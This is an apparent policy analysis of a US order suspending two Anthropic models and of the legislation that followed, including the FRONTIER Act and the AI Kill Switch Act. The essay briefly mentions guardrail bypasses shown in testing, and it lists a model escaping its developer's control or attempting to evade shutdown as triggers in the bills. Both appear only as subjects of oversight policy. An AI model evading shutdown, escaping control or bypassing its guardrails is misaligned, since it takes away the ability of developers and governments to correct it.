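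Without a published evaluation, competitors cannot tell whether this was the reason. Senator Angus King told CyberScoop, in *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, that the administration's declared hostility to the company made him sceptical. Representative Bennie Thompson said political appointees were making the decisions and that companies were "left guessing on how to comply". Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended treating AI hacking as a national security issue but did not want the response to disadvantage American companies or allied partners.

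Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models, as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The company had an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound if no developer can prevent every bypass. A government that treats any bypass as disqualifying must then either stop all releases or enforce the standard selectively. To avoid both, it has to specify how serious a bypass must be to disqualify a model.

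### Foreign customers: what they said and what they did

Politicians in allied countries reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the loss of the two models showed the danger of relying too heavily on particular ones, according to Axios. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Any pilot of Fable 5 must have been very new, since the model had been on sale for only three days.

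These statements show alarm, but most of the policies that politicians cited alongside them predate the order. In early June, the European Commission proposed its technology sovereignty package to expand European chips, cloud services and AI. Canada published its AI strategy the week before the order. The order therefore cannot have caused these plans, though it gave their supporters a vivid example.

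The US government changed its behaviour, evidently because officials thought the damage went beyond a few angry quotes. On July 16, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely disable American technology abroad, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). The talking points went out worldwide, according to the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

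In South Korea, the country most directly involved, large companies were still adopting Claude. On June 17, while both models were offline, Anthropic (2026) announced that the internet company NAVER had deployed its coding tool across its whole engineering organisation. LG's IT subsidiary was giving Claude to thousands of employees, and Samsung's was deploying it across Samsung Electronics. The science ministry agreed to exchange information with Anthropic on AI-enabled cyber threats. Tom's Hardware says Anthropic named SK Telecom as a local partner, but SK Telecom does not appear in Anthropic's announcement as updated on June 18.

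These deals are evidence of how the companies behaved, but only weak evidence of the order's effect. The companies had probably negotiated them before June 12, and they could use Anthropic's older models. It would be more informative to know whether they renewed their contracts a year later or gave part of the work to a second supplier.

Indian firms are similarly exposed. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and to build Claude-based products for clients in regulated industries. A ban on access by foreign persons could therefore disrupt its work and its clients' services. The partnership is not evidence of how Indian customers reacted to the June order.

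Investors' advisers mostly made predictions. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that businesses cannot rely on something that "could be switched off", according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to worry about future OpenAI and Google models too, which he thought would give open models a big advantage. Axios added that reluctance to sign contracts could limit Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth just before their planned stock-market listings.

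The effect may be smaller than this. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to worry the administration. A bank in Paris that installs an open-weight model as an emergency backup may still go on paying for Claude for years.

None of this commentary measures a shift towards domestic or open-weight models. The closest evidence is a Wired article, cited by Bracy, about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that are leaving or planning to leave large American technology companies because they fear a "kill switch". But that article covers American technology in general. The order has clearly made foreign politicians more critical of American AI, but its effect on what customers buy is still unknown.

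### A statutory power to block releases

Amodei had called for a law on dangerous releases only days before the June 12 letter. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed requiring some companies to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, and to hire independent evaluators to check the results. The requirements would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

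A government agency could seek fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court, and might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

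Such a law would address Anthropic's complaint about arbitrary treatment and its competitors' complaint about unpredictability. But it would also slow the government down, because an agency that could not rely on its own view of the risk would have to wait for an evaluator, even if a tester had just shown it a new bypass. For emergencies, Anthropic proposes allowing temporary measures that would lapse unless a court upheld them.

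The company later circulated a much narrower draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

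The bypass that Amazon demonstrated would almost certainly not have met this standard, which is both the draft's main attraction for Anthropic and its critics' main objection. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, argued that the draft would make a dangerous model much harder to stop than the leading bill in Congress would. Another weakness, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, is that evaluators would not need a licence and could compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

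A company that has just lost two products to a government order knows how such orders can go wrong, but it is not neutral about how hard they should be to issue. OpenAI's proposal is even weaker in this respect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a release.

### Written reasons and review under the FRONTIER Act

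The leading bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House on July 23. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its damage thresholds resemble those in Anthropic's draft, but the Secretary could act without going to court first. The bill would also require Commerce to answer several of the questions in the House letter that Obernolte and co-sponsor Scott Franklin had signed five weeks earlier.

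If the bill had been law on June 12 and had covered Fable 5, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. He could then have issued a provisional order with immediate effect. The order would have had to describe the practices that created the risk, the criteria for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the danger. He would have had to send copies to congressional committees within three days.

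Anthropic would have had 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce another 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have had to show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making new findings.

With these rules, Anthropic would have learned much sooner what it had to do, but its case would not have reached a judge. Under the bill, courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, and the June shutdown lasted only 18 days. The Secretary also appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. Commerce would have to publish its written reasons for rescinding a provisional order, but not the order itself, so a customer in Seoul might learn nothing official during a short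 suspension.

Officials would lose some secrecy. They could redact published orders and give Congress a classified annex. But at the hearing, they would have to show the developer all the information they had relied on, and that requirement has no exception for classified material. If the case depended on an intelligence source inside a foreign company, the Secretary might have to choose between protecting the source and keeping the order.

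The bill would also weaken Anthropic's best argument from June, that other models could do the same things. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, unless the source is a foundation model (a general-purpose system such as Claude or GPT). Anthropic could still argue that the flaws in Amazon's test were already known, or that Fable 5 would not contribute materially to a catastrophe.

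More seriously, Commerce might be able to avoid these procedures altogether. The bill makes its emergency power the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The June 12 letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Lutnick could send the same letter again and say he was enforcing export law. A court might look behind the stated reason, and David Sacks's remarks about a "cyber weapon" would help a developer persuade it to do so. It would be safer for Congress to say explicitly whether the procedures also apply to export letters about hosted models.

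### Published capability thresholds

Competitors mainly want to know what would make their own models subject to an order. The FRONTIER Act sets the same threshold as the AI Diffusion Rule, 10^26 training operations. But the computing power needed to build a dangerous model may fall as training methods improve, and the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A model trained with fewer operations could therefore be exempt from the emergency power even if it was very good at hacking.

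A capability threshold would address the actual concern more directly. The government could require a review of any model that can break into well-defended test networks at a stated success rate without expert help. Officials would then have to treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the same if they scored the same. They would also have to say whether a score obtained by bypassing a model's guardrails counts, which was the central dispute in June.

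Testing takes time, and any published score will become outdated. The government could publish the threshold and procedure while keeping the test problems secret. The existing voluntary review framework keeps all three secret, so it does little to reassure a company that was not at the White House briefing.

### Clearing partners in advance

If partners needed clearance in advance, concerns like the one officials raised about SK Telecom would be resolved before the customer received access. Commerce and Anthropic already used a version of this when the June 26 letter released Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex.

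The annex is a poor model in one respect, because Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. Clearance would be more useful to developers if the government could reverse it only because of new information. Developers would then have a reason to submit a complete list early, which would partly offset the incentive to hide partners. Officials should also have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, after which silence counts as approval. Otherwise they could block a partner indefinitely by not responding.

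Clearance would slow access for defenders, and the government would learn which foreign companies were looking for flaws in their own systems. A Korean carrier might not want American intelligence agencies to know that. Clearance also works only for small programmes like Glasswing, because nobody could clear the hundreds of millions of people who might use Fable 5.

### Exceptions for allies

Advance clearance does not help a foreign customer who fears that the US government will cut off their entire country. A licence exception could exempt customers in listed allied countries from future restrictions on hosted models, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did for model weights. Under such an exception, British hospitals and French banks would have kept their access in June unless the government had evidence against them in particular.

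South Korea shows the limits of an exception for allies. Any sensible list of allies would include it, yet the customer that first alarmed the White House was Korean. Officials would want to exclude individual companies with ties to China, and foreign customers would want to know the grounds. An exception would also attract hostile users, who could pose as Canadians or set up a company in Seoul. Allied governments would therefore have to help check customers and share information about their own firms.

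Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that Washington cannot promise allies that it will never cut them off, but can set clear rules for when it may do so and eventually write those rules into law. This seems more credible than Rubio's approach of telling allies not to worry. A public rule could limit cut-offs to named threats, require notice to the allied government and set an expiry date. Officials would lose some of the element of surprise, which matters much less when they cut off a hospital than when they cut off a spy.

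### The other bills in Congress

Some proposals would strengthen the government's powers but do little to restore trust. The Remote Access Security Act would settle Commerce's authority over hosted access but would not add the hearings or time limits in the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Lieu also signed the June letter to Lutnick.

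According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill's triggers would include loss of control, a model's attempts to evade shutdown, and conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would have to build the technical means to throttle or suspend their models, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The triggers concern a model's behavior, so a customer's alleged link to China would not qualify. Foreign governments may still notice that Congress was considering a mandatory kill switch a week after Rubio told diplomats to play down talk of one.

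Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The tests could reduce unequal treatment if officials applied them to every leading developer.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By then, attention had moved to a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting. Semafor described it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. If the final text covers only those risks, it will not apply to a model that finds software flaws, and a private letter will still be Commerce's most obvious tool in the next case like Fable 5.
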